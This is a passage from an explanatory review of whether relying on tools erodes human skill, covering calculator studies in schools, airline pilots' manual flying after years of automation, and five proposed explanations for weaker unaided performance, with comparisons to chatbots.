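Only the tests without a calculator show whether pupils' own skill suffered, and the two groups did almost equally well on them. Hodgen and colleagues also describe the larger gains in tests with a calculator as gains in calculation skill, but a pupil who types 456 × 3 and copies down the answer hasn't shown that they could work it out by hand.

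If the comparison pupils worked by hand in both kinds of test, these figures give a rough estimate of how far scores would drop when calculators are taken away. In Ellington's data, calculators added 0.41 standard deviations (*a* − *c*) and the loss of skill (*c* − *u*) was 0.02, so taking them away would lower scores by about 0.43. In Hembree and Dessart's data, the drop is about 0.50, and the loss of skill is negative (a gain). The sums are approximate because different studies went into each average, but nearly all of the drop comes from losing the calculator's help.

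The small advantage Hembree and Dessart found for calculator users may not be real. Hodgen and colleagues rate the quality of Hembree and Dessart's analysis as medium and Ellington's as high, and they give Ellington's more weight because calculators and pupils' familiarity with them had changed so much since the early studies. The results Ellington averaged also varied a good deal between studies, for unexplained reasons, so some ways of using calculators may have helped while others did harm.

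The National Mathematics Advisory Panel's *Final Report*, a stricter review written for the US president in 2008, came to a similar conclusion. Only 11 studies met its standard for rigor. In those studies, calculators had limited or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding over periods of up to a year. Only one of the 11 was less than 20 years old.

In most of these classrooms, pupils used calculators alongside ordinary lessons in written methods, so the studies don't show what would happen if calculators replaced those lessons. Hembree concluded that calculators improve the average pupil's pencil-and-paper skills when used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction".

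### The exception at age nine or ten

In Hembree and Dessart's analysis, calculators did harm in one school year, the American fourth grade (ages nine to ten). Across seven studies, fourth-graders who had used calculators scored 0.15 standard deviations lower than comparison pupils on tests taken without calculators. The average calculator user would have outscored about 44% of the comparison pupils instead of 50%.

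Fourth grade is roughly when children are meant to finish learning their multiplication tables. Ontario's curriculum, for example, expects them to multiply up to 9 × 9 by the end of that year. Calculators may therefore take away practice when it matters most. This explanation is reasonable, but if it were the whole explanation, calculators should have harmed third graders too, and Hembree found no such harm. With only seven studies and many grades and skills compared, the fourth-grade result could also be chance.

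Hodgen and colleagues cite an analysis of a 2007 international maths test that found a similar pattern by age. Nine- and ten-year-olds did worse in countries that let them use calculators without restriction than in countries that restricted or banned calculators. Thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds did better in countries with unrestricted use than in countries with a ban. These data can't show that calculators caused the pattern, because countries differ in many other ways that affect maths scores.

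In the United States, The Nation's Report Card's *Classroom Context* reports that fourth-graders who never used a calculator in maths tests scored 242 on the 2009 national assessment, those who sometimes did scored 237, and those who always did scored 208. The 34-point gap between "never" and "always" is far larger than any gap in the experiments, most likely because teachers let struggling pupils use calculators all the time. The five-point gap between "never" and "sometimes" is closer to what the experiments suggest.

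Hodgen and colleagues advise that primary pupils should not use calculators every day and that secondary pupils should have freer access. This advice fits the evidence, but the evidence for limiting young children's use comes mainly from these correlations and seven old studies.

### Trying to remember the answer

Single-lesson experiments suggest why a calculator might hurt some children and not others. In one, by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz, third-graders spent a class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out the answers themselves and others read them from a calculator, and all used a calculator to check. They then took a test that included problems they had not practised.

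Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) reports that children who knew few multiplication facts did worse on the test if they had read the answers from a calculator. For children who already knew some, using a calculator made no difference. Calculator users got through more problems and made fewer errors during practice, so practice results were again a poor guide to what a child had learned.

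The underlying pattern is that people remember an answer better if they produce it themselves than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. A child who doesn't know 7 × 8 has to hold the problem in mind while adding sevens to reach 56, but can get 56 from a calculator without thinking about either number. A child who half remembers the answer, though, will probably think "56" while pressing the keys, so the calculator only confirms it.

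Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre (2019), in *Expediting arithmetic automaticity*, tested how much this attempt to remember matters. They taught people unfamiliar arithmetic problems and varied how people could compute the answers they couldn't recall: in their heads, with an ordinary calculator, or with a calculator whose keys were scrambled. People later remembered the most answers after practising with the scrambled calculator.

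A scrambled keypad teaches no arithmetic, but it is slow and annoying to use, so people had more reason to search their memory first. Pyke and colleagues also found that once someone had started computing, in their head or on a calculator, the answer rarely came to mind partway through. They conclude that learners should try to recall an answer before doing anything else. On this evidence, a calculator does the most harm when it is so quick that people don't try to remember the answer first.

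Prior knowledge would then protect children because they can only try to remember something they have already seen. But the third-graders' results may only reflect that children who already knew most of the answers had little left to learn in one lesson, so neither method could have helped them much. The experiment doesn't show that these children could rely on a calculator for years without getting slower.

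### What happened when schools changed their policy

The Calculator-Aware Number project, which ran in England from 1985 to 1989, let primary pupils use calculators throughout and redesigned the teaching around them. Teachers showed children how to calculate mentally by breaking numbers into parts, and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using.

In a follow-up by Ruthven, these pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent than pupils from other schools, according to Hodgen and colleagues. They also used calculators less and mental methods more. In the other schools, daily quick-fire questions had given children the idea that mental arithmetic is something to do fast or give up on. The follow-up can't separate the effect of the calculators from the effect of the teaching that came with them, and the gains may not have lasted. Cambridge Mathematics (2017), a research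 group at the University of Cambridge, reports no clear overall long-term effect on the pupils' later results. It also notes that children with calculators at home tend to come from different kinds of family than children without them, which complicates comparisons between schools.

England later moved the other way, removing calculators from the national maths tests for eleven-year-olds in 2014. A new curriculum also postponed their use until near the end of primary school. *Calculators in the classroom*, a post by the textbook company Maths — No Problem!, cites the Education Endowment Foundation's guidance to argue that teachers should start using calculators in lessons.

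Changes in test scores after the policy can't show whether calculators had weakened arithmetic. The new curriculum also changed much else about what children learned and when. In 2016 new tests with a different scoring scale replaced the old ones, so results before and after aren't comparable. The policy applied to state schools across England at once, so there was no similar group of English schools that kept the old tests. Even if the test had stayed the same, a fall in the first year might only have been the immediate effect of losing the calculator, since some pupils had been taught to use one.

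Banning calculators from a test probably influences teaching, because teachers prepare pupils for what the test contains. The National Mathematics Advisory Panel recommended keeping calculators out of questions meant to measure computation, because the questions don't measure that skill if pupils use calculators.

### Adults who grew up with calculators

The classroom studies are short, and most of those in Ellington's analysis tested pupils as soon as the teaching ended. Too few retested them later for her to say whether the results last. The best long-term evidence comes from comparing university students of different generations.

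*Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students* (LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie, 2017) reports that Canadian students in 2010 were about half as fluent, counting both speed and accuracy, as students in the early 1990s on problems such as 52 − 19 and 127 × 9. Elsewhere it gives the decline as 25–40% over 20 years. In Northern Ireland, the average score on a broader test of mathematical reasoning fell from 53% in 1992 to 41% in 2002. Psychology students there scored 46% on the same test in 2013.

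The decline in Canada was related to when students said they had started using a calculator, but children who find arithmetic hard may get one sooner. Calculators had also been in classrooms since the 1970s, so many of the students tested in the early 1990s had grown up with them too.

LeFevre and colleagues put more emphasis on schools. In the late 1990s many Canadian provinces broadened their maths curriculum, which left less time for practising arithmetic, and teachers encouraged children to use several strategies instead of the quickest one. Students' methods fit this account, since they understood division but had not practised it enough. They recalled the answer to 48 ÷ 6 only about 40% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, subtracted repeatedly, or started from a fact they knew, such as 6 × 6 = 36, and added two sixes.

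Canada's curriculum can't explain what happened in Northern Ireland, though. Another possibility is that universities were admitting more students, including more who were weak at maths. Calculators may have contributed in both places, but these comparisons can't show how much.

These students were mostly young adults who had never become fluent, so if calculators harmed them, it was by keeping them from learning arithmetic. There is almost no evidence on whether people who were once quick at arithmetic lose that skill after years of relying on a calculator. The National Mathematics Advisory Panel cites a finding that 58% of American adults can't calculate a 10% tip on a lunch bill. This doesn't show that calculators weakened the skill, because the panel gives no earlier figure for comparison and many of those adults may never have learned it.

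Surveys of adults of different ages don't isolate the effect of calculators. Charron, Fischer and Meljac (2008), in *Arithmetic after School*, used a 2004 French national survey to study mental arithmetic across adulthood, and noted that few studies had looked at adult numeracy. A 60-year-old in that survey left school before cheap calculators existed and a 25-year-old didn't, but they also differ in age, schooling and working life. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test the same people at 25 and again at 50, and record how much arithmetic they did by hand in between.

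### Does a chatbot have the same safeguards?

Calculators probably did less harm in schools than they could have because most pupils learned the basic facts and written methods before or while using them, and because the calculator did only one step of a problem.

Suppose a school is taking 130 pupils on a trip and each coach holds 40. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide to divide and to realise that 3.25 means four coaches. Because the calculator does only the division, it may give pupils more time to practise this reasoning, which would explain the small gains in problem solving. A pupil who gives a chatbot the teacher's exact question can get the answer "four coaches" without practising either the division or the reasoning.

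The most useful lesson from calculators is probably to teach the skill first. That is still possible with chatbots, but it is harder for most of what they do than for multiplication. A teacher can check in a few minutes whether a child knows the times tables, but learning to write an argument or design a program takes years, with no obvious point at which the basics are finished. Knowing the basics may also protect people less, since even adults who had solved every pretest problem in the GPT-5 fraction experiments did slightly worse after losing the chatbot.

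Schools can also control calculators more easily than chatbots. A teacher can collect the calculators before a lesson on long division, but a pupil with a chatbot on a phone can have it do the homework, which is where much of the practice happens. However, a chatbot's designers can choose how much of a problem it solves. GPT Tutor gave Turkish pupils hints and left them to find the solution, so in that respect it was more like a calculator than GPT Base was.

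## How well do airline pilots fly by hand after years with the autopilot?

Most airline pilots can still steer an aircraft by hand after years with the autopilot, though less precisely if they have had little recent practice. They have more trouble with the thinking that computers normally do for them, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is or working out which instrument has failed. Some of this is probably a real loss of skill, which the studies of chatbots and calculators could not establish.

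A real loss of skill is easier to detect in pilots because all of them once had to show that they could fly by hand to a fixed standard. A pilot who now falls short of it has probably lost some skill. Airlines also retest pilots regularly in simulators, and onboard recorders store the details of each flight. Pilots still have to be able to take over if the automation fails.

### What the computers do

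Without automation, a pilot constantly reads the instruments, decides how to move the controls, and moves them. The flight director works out which way to steer and shows the direction on the pilot's display. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed.

Before departure, pilots enter the route into the flight management computer as a list of points, with heights and speeds. The computer then tracks the aircraft's position, calculates times and fuel, and directs the aircraft to each point in turn. Another system monitors the instruments and alerts the crew when one fails. Pilots are still supposed to check all this, for example by comparing a new course with the chart.

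Airline pilots do little of their flying by hand. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory for airlines in the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes of an average flight. In one European study, long-haul captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, compared with 16.6 for short-haul first officers. At five minutes a flight, that is roughly 17 minutes of hand flying a month for the captains and 83 for the first officers.

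### Taking the systems away one at a time

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 volunteers who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. In a NASA simulator, they flew by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and again with neither. They also flew arrivals with all the automation on. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

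During arrivals, pilots missed 8% of their assigned speeds with full automation, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it. They missed 2%, 10% and 10% of their assigned altitudes under the same three conditions. None of these differences was statistically significant, and pilots almost never left their course. Casner and colleagues conclude that hand skills were mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

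That conclusion is convincing for steering but less so for speed. With only 16 pilots, the study could easily miss a real doubling of errors. Pilots also struggled with speed when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and two in the other. The paper's text and table differ on which condition had the 12 misses.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground, without the flight management computer. All but one could still tune the equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should give up on landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

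Casner and colleagues then made three instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that would have warned the crew.

| Failed instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Worked out the problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
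| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

A stall happens when the wings stop producing enough lift, usually because the aircraft is flying too slowly or with its nose too high. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times. Pilots who said their airline's training sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others.

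The evidence that the pilots lost skill is strongest for navigation, because all 16 had trained extensively with beacons and none still practised with them. It is weaker for instrument failures, because nobody had tested these pilots on the same failures earlier in their careers. Pilots of older aircraft might also be slow to distrust a faulty altimeter, and the study did not include any. A real copilot might have pointed out mistakes, but the simulated one only followed orders.

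Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots lose these thinking skills when they stop following what the computer is doing. Every two minutes or so, they asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). But some pilots may be less attentive in general, which would produce the same correlations without any loss of skill.

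### Does recent practice matter more than experience?

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) gave 66 Boeing 737 pilots a harder hand-flying test. The simulated aircraft had one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Pilots had to follow radio beams towards the runway, then abandon the landing because of low cloud. Their experience ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours. In the previous month, they had flown an average of three approaches by hand out of about 25 flights.

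An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as good at handling the aircraft and 22% as noticeably weaker but tolerable. All of them, including the weaker group, had just passed a regular licence check. Total flying hours were unrelated to performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier speed (correlation magnitude 0.44). Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) later published a journal article on this relationship.

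Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than long-term experience, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Twelve measures of flying were significantly related to recent hand-flown approaches, and six to career hours in less automated aircraft. However, the reported probabilities imply a more lenient, one-sided test for recent practice. Only five of the 12 would be significant on the two-sided test used for career hours. One of the five is steady speed, which matters for safety, whereas career hours were related only to how pilots moved the controls and not to how accurately the aircraft flew.

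Ebbatson suggested repeating the test with long-haul pilots, who get even less practice. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, the two groups whose landings appear above. The airline scheduled almost all of them for the test instead of asking for volunteers, which kept confident pilots from selecting themselves. Near the end of a simulated flight to Munich, the autopilot failed and they had to land by hand.

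On average, the captains strayed from the ideal path by more than twice as much as the first officers. Seven of the 27 captains (26%) exceeded a limit that applies in licence tests, compared with two of the 30 first officers (7%). But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) separated the effects of rank and route type by comparing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: long-haul captains, long-haul first officers, short-haul captains and short-haul first officers. Fleet type was the best predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice also predicted performance better than total flying hours or time since flight school. Age and rank are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between long-haul and short-haul pilots,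 though differences between their aircraft might.

Short-haul pilots also fly highly automated aircraft, but they get more practice because they land more often. A long-haul pilot who flew every landing by hand would still make only a few a month. The result is therefore stronger evidence of skill decay from lack of practice than of harm from automation itself, although the paper's subtitle attributes the erosion of these skills to automation.

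A 1995 experiment by Veillette compared pilots of automated aircraft with pilots of conventional ones. Haslbeck and colleagues report that, in that experiment, the pilots used to automation strayed significantly further from the ideal path when flying by hand. This comes closer to measuring *c* − *u* because the comparison pilots had less automation, but the two groups may also have differed in the airline careers that led them to their aircraft.

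Pilots can misjudge their own ability too. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to perform five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline licence. By contrast, 77% of Ebbatson's pilots thought that flying automated aircraft had made them worse.

Results that fell below the licence standard are better evidence of real loss of skill than anything in the chatbot experiments. They are not conclusive, because pilots can rehearse for a licence test, whereas the pilots in Haslbeck and colleagues' study lost the autopilot unexpectedly in the early hours of the morning. The same pilots might have met the standard on an ordinary test day.

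More recent evidence comes mainly from airlines' flight data and surveys. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a presentation by Sunjoo Advani, who runs an aviation consultancy. At one airline, 25–30% of pilots used a lot of rudder, which is poor technique on an airliner, after switching off the autopilot during the approach. These approaches did not necessarily end in bad landings, and without earlier data nobody can tell whether the habit is new.

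Advani also described a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level with the automation off. However, the instructor was flying in "direct law", a backup mode in which computers no longer smooth the pilot's control movements. Flying in this mode is harder than ordinary hand flying, and pilots rarely encounter it.

### Two accidents

On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when its airspeed sensors gave faulty readings. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots took over. They stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had warned that automation leaves people to take over in the situations they are least prepared for.

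*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, a paper about ships, presents the crash as a case of skill degradation. It quotes the French investigators, who listed the lack of any training in hand flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. But if the pilots had never trained for this, the finding suggests that they never learned the skill, not that they lost it.

The second accident came on July 6, 2013, when Asiana flight 214 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly, hit a seawall short of the runway and broke apart, killing three passengers. The crew had expected the autothrottle to maintain their speed, but it was in a mode that did not. RASG-PA reports that the US investigators repeatedly mentioned the pilots' lack of proficiency in manual flight and listed it as a contributing factor. The investigators also blamed the complexity of the automation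 and how poorly the manuals and training explained it.

Better hand flying might have prevented the Asiana crash, but so might a clearer understanding of the autothrottle or closer attention to the speed display. Accident investigators can establish what a crew did and what training they had received, but they usually can't tell how well the same pilots would have flown ten years earlier (*b*) or how well similar pilots without automation would have handled the same emergency (*c*).

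Accidents are also a biased sample. If a crew loses its airspeed readings and carries on safely, there may be an incident report but no long public investigation. Two crashes therefore show that poor manual flying can be fatal, but they are little evidence of how many pilots have the problem. RASG-PA makes a similar point about Asiana 214 and turns to Haslbeck and Hoermann's 126 pilots for evidence that depends less on one extreme event.

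### Have pilots gone back to flying by hand?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had begun urging more hand flying before the Asiana crash. In a January 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), it recommended that pilots turn off the autopilot when their workload was low, even during some cruise flight, according to NBAA (2013), a US business aviation association. In a second alert in 2017, it said that airline policies should encourage hand flying and that crews should weigh the risks before choosing to do it (Werfelman, 2017).

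The most complete advice is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), Advisory Circular 120-123, which is not legally binding. It recommends that pilots sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals, and possibly entire flights, by hand. It also recommends practising with different combinations of systems switched off, which would exercise more of the skills in the Casner experiment than steering alone would. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that pilots may do well on familiar simulator exercises without having the broader skill.

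The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which updates a 2013 bulletin, encourages hand-flying practice in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. But EASA wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers on board. EASA judged that the problem did not justify a mandatory safety directive.

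Practising hand flying on a passenger flight carries its own risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose pilots chose to fly by hand into East Midlands Airport in England in fairly good weather. They had not set the flight director correctly, drifted above the proper path and switched the flight director off. The pilot at the controls then let the speed fall too far and landed heavily with the nose too high, and the tail struck the runway. The investigators cited inadequate manual flying skill as a significant contributory factor. An airline could respond to such an accident by banning hand flying or by having pilots practise more often in easier conditions.

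It is unclear whether pilots now fly by hand more than they did before 2013. The FAA used a survey to find out how US airlines had applied its 2017 alert. The figure of less than five minutes a flight dates from 2024, two years after the circular, but there is no comparable earlier average. EASA says European airlines' policies still range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

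Advani's survey of 22 or 23 airlines found more agreement. All the European respondents said their pilots practised hand flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights. But the sample was small, the answers came from managers, and the pilots may have practised very little.

The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, surveyed 5,650 pilots about manual flying for a report published in 2020. RASG-PA, a regional aviation safety group, gives the results for Latin America and the Caribbean, where 62% said their airline did not support manual flying without limitations. On recent ordinary flights, 28% said they had flown by hand only during take-off and landing.

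Some pilots also fear getting into trouble. Airlines monitor flight data for unusual speeds, heights and angles, and a pilot who is out of practice is more likely to trigger an alert. Respondents to Advani's survey said this discourages pilots from practising, and that less experienced pilots practise least. RASG-PA recommends that airlines tolerate somewhat larger deviations from pilots who are practising by hand until they improve.

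*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that medicine follow aviation's example by preserving surgeons' ability to work without AI and testing it periodically. Pilots' experience suggests that advice alone may not get people to practise much, especially if they expect to be penalised for mistakes made while practising.

### Fewer accidents, weaker skills

These findings don't mean that airliners would be safer without autopilots. RASG-PA reproduces Airbus figures showing that, since 1958, newer and more automated generations of jets have had lower rates of fatal accidents. EASA says automation makes routine flying more precise and gives pilots more time to monitor the flight. But newer jets differ in other ways too, and pilot training and air traffic control have also changed, so automation can't explain the whole improvement.

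Incident reports are also somewhat reassuring. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes compared reports of poorly controlled approaches that pilots had flown by hand, and found no significant difference between reports from pilots of conventional and highly automated aircraft. But pilots choose which incidents to report, so this is a weaker test of skill than a simulator.

Automation can weaken pilots' skills and still make flying safer because crews rarely need to fly without it. Suppose it fails unexpectedly on one flight in 10,000, and the loss of skill raises the chance of a crash on such a flight from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. That adds two crashes per 10 million flights. If automation prevents more than two crashes on the other 9,999,000 flights, passengers are safer overall. The same loss of skill would do 100 times as much harm with a tool that failed one time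 in 100.

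## Why does unaided performance fall?

The pilots who struggled without their computers had probably lost some skill, but people can also do worse without a tool with their skills intact. Unaided performance may fall for at least five reasons. People may have stopped practising a skill they once had (disuse), or never learned a skill because the tool did the work that would have taught them (missed learning). They may have got out of the habit of paying close attention (low vigilance), or find unaided work too slow or tiresome to keep at (changed effort). Their deadlines may also have been set with the tool in mind, and their colleagues may have adapted to it (reorganised work).

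Missed learning and changes in effort best explain the results of the short chatbot experiments, and disuse best explains the pilots' trouble with radio beacons. No single explanation covers all the evidence, and several can act at once.

### Disuse

Without practice, mental skills tend to fade more than physical ones. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) cites as an example the Casner experiment, in which pilots could still steer but lost track of where they were and what came next. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI assistants to erode skills faster than older automation did, because the assistants take over mental work such as recognising patterns and choosing what to do.

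That is an extrapolation, because Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skills when they wrote their paper. An assistant may also leave people with more practice than an autopilot does. A radiologist with AI still looks at scans all day, while a pilot who follows the flight computer may not tune a radio beacon for years.

If disuse is the cause, performance should fall only among people who once had the skill. After months or years without practice, they should do worst on the steps that the tool always performed, and they should recover gradually as they practise again.

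### Missed learning

People remember less of what they hand over to a tool. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) reviews what prompts people to do this and how it affects their thinking. In one of the best-known studies, Sparrow and colleagues (2011) reported that people remembered statements less well after typing them if they expected the computer to save the text. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, note that findings of this kind have not always replicated. The best-known failure doesn't refute the memory result, because it concerned a different experiment in the 2011 paper, on whether hard questions make people think of computers. It is still a reason not to rely on that paper alone.

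*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) provides stronger evidence. The researchers asked 172 students to copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet that showed either the original or the copy, never both at once. Half the students had to wait two seconds whenever they looked back at the original. These students looked back less often (2.3 times per arrangement instead of 3.6), so they had to remember more at a time. They were slower (55 seconds compared with 49, not counting the waits), but in a surprise test they put 7.1 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 5.9 for the other students.

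In a later experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues forced some people to look back as often as possible but told them that a memory test was coming. The warning almost completely made up for the harm to their memory. So using the tablet as a memory aid did not prevent learning, but most people had no reason to memorise the pictures unless they expected a test. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot for a formula may remember it if they know they will need it tomorrow.

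The guidance hypothesis, from research on how people learn movements, is a similar idea. A golfer whose coach comments on every swing improves quickly, but may come to depend on the comments instead of learning to feel a bad swing. In a later test without the coach, that golfer should do worse than one who got comments only now and then.

However, a person who has no idea where to start may learn more with help than without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points to the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps learners who don't understand a problem becomes redundant or disruptive once they do.

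If missed learning is the cause, beginners should be affected most, along with experts working on something new to them. The shortfall should appear from the first session. Performance should not recover by itself, because people have to learn the skill for the first time.

### Low vigilance

Bainbridge had warned that people would have difficulty taking over from an automated system, and in 1995 Endsley and Kiris named this the "out-of-the-loop" problem. People who only watch a system make decisions understand the situation less well and are slower to decide for themselves when it fails.

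*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 studies of this problem. The more of a task the automation did, the better people performed while it worked and the worse they performed when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect: "the higher the trees, the harder they fall".

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. After everyone had practised by hand, half the students used software that highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close and left the student to decide what to do. The other half used software that moved the aircraft for them. Both programs missed 6 of 30 conflicts. When the software missed one, the students whose software moved the aircraft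 took longer to step in. They had practised by hand no more than a few hours earlier, so disuse can't explain the delay. But nobody did the main task without software, so the experiment doesn't show how using either program compares with having no help.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict how people will perform in complex real systems. In a control room, for example, several people watch the same process and can warn one another.

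Macnamara and colleagues distinguish complacency from loss of skill. Complacency should end when the tool is taken away, because someone can't trust an autopilot too much if it is switched off, but the loss of skill remains. Complacency should therefore do most harm when a tool fails without anyone noticing, and much less when a firm announces in advance that it will cancel a service.

The exception would be a habit that continues after the tool is removed. For example, the Polish endoscopists may have learned to wait for the software's markings. That habit should fade over days or weeks of work without the software.

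### Changed effort

People may still be able to do a task alone but be less willing to. Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people who had used a chatbot gave up on more problems. The first is that quick answers change people's idea of how long a task should take. Three minutes on a fraction problem feels long to someone who has just received several answers in seconds. If that person then turns to the chatbot more often, the next unaided problem feels longer still. The second is that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do, so they may give up on problems they could have solved.

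The fraction experiments did not test either idea directly, because Liu and colleagues recorded how many problems people skipped but not how hard the work felt. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from experiments in which 2,691 people did short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medalists. People expected working alone to take more mental effort than it did (2.66 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale). They also expected AI to save 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 7. On the easiest tasks, people with AI were 10 seconds slower, partly because they had to write or paste in a prompt.

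In another of these experiments, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the next tasks, and the others for 27.7%. This fits the idea that using AI leads to more use, but people could still choose AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have given up without it. People also estimated that the tasks would take 99 seconds alone, close to the actual 94. That is some evidence against a distorted sense of time, although Yu and colleagues did not compare the estimates of heavy and light users.

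Florean and colleagues came closer to testing how difficult work feels after a tool is removed. In an online experiment, students planned the shortest route between places on a map, following rules about the order of visits. Some practised on maps that highlighted the places to visit, and others on plain maps. Some groups then switched to the other kind of map.

On plain maps, students who had lost the highlighting took about 260 seconds per map, while a group that had never had it took 218. The students who had lost it also rated the maps as harder (5.4 or 5.1 on a seven-point scale, depending on how much help they had had, against 4.7). They may not have been exaggerating, since they were also slower.

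In an earlier experiment by the same team, students who could draw on their maps and then lost the pen needed about 70 seconds more per map, but students who gained a pen saved only 30. A firm that measured how much time an AI assistant saved when it was introduced might therefore underestimate how much work will slow when it is removed. The difference between losing and gaining a pen disappeared among students who were good at holding positions in mind.

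If changed effort is the cause, experienced people should also do worse, mostly on tedious work that they can put off or abandon. The effect should start within minutes, shrink when something important depends on the result, and fade as people get used to the slower pace.

### Reorganised work

A workplace can come to depend on a tool even if nobody there has lost any skill. Suppose a translation agency takes on twice as many clients because an AI assistant drafts every text. If the assistant is taken away, the translators fall behind, although each of them translates as well as before. A colleague who never used the assistant also falls behind, because the agency now sets every deadline assuming that everyone has it.

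In this explanation, unlike the others, the cause is the job rather than the person. A translator from the agency should perform normally on a translation test in a quiet room with plenty of time. Recovery depends on how fast the agency can turn away clients or move deadlines. The evidence comes mainly from self-reports, as in the Korean diary study.

The table lists what we should see if each explanation is right. The last column is inferred from each explanation, not from measured recovery times.

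| Explanation | Who does worse | On which tasks | When it starts | How performance returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | People who once had the skill | Steps the tool always did, especially mental ones | After months or years | Gradually, with practice |
| Missed learning | Beginners, and experts facing something new | Anything they never worked out themselves | In the first session | Only by learning the skill |
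| Low vigilance | Anyone supervising a reliable tool | Noticing a failure and taking over | Within hours | Almost at once, or over days if a habit has formed |
| Changed effort | Anyone used to quick answers | Tedious work that people can abandon | Within minutes | At once if the stakes are high, otherwise as people adjust |
| Reorganised work | Everyone in the workplace, including non-users | Work with tight deadlines or many people | As the workplace adapts | When schedules and duties change |

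### Do people know what they can do alone?

Macnamara and colleagues argue that people who use AI may not notice their skills fading. A surgeon who stops operating for a year knows they are out of practice, but one who operates every day with an AI assistant keeps seeing successful operations and may not realise that the assistant now chooses the technique. Learners may similarly mistake the ease of assisted work for understanding. The accountants' case fits this argument, but Macnamara and colleagues offer the argument as a hypothesis to test.

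People misjudge work they have done with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people who used a chatbot on questions from the American law school admission test scored about 3 points above a comparison score, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. These scores were assisted, so they don't show what people believe they can do alone. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that people who routinely hand over work judge themselves somewhat less accurately, and that relying on outside systems can inflate how much they think they know.

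The Middlebury students are a counterexample. When Contractor and Reyes asked them to predict their test scores, students with and without access to AI underrated themselves by a similar amount. Those given access predicted 37.2% and the others 37.8%, while the actual average was 51.2%. The students without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, while those given access put its effect at 3.0 points, close to the 3.9 that Contractor and Reyes estimated in this analysis. Experience seems to have made these students more realistic about AI, although in Yu's experiments people who had just used it became more convinced that it saved time.

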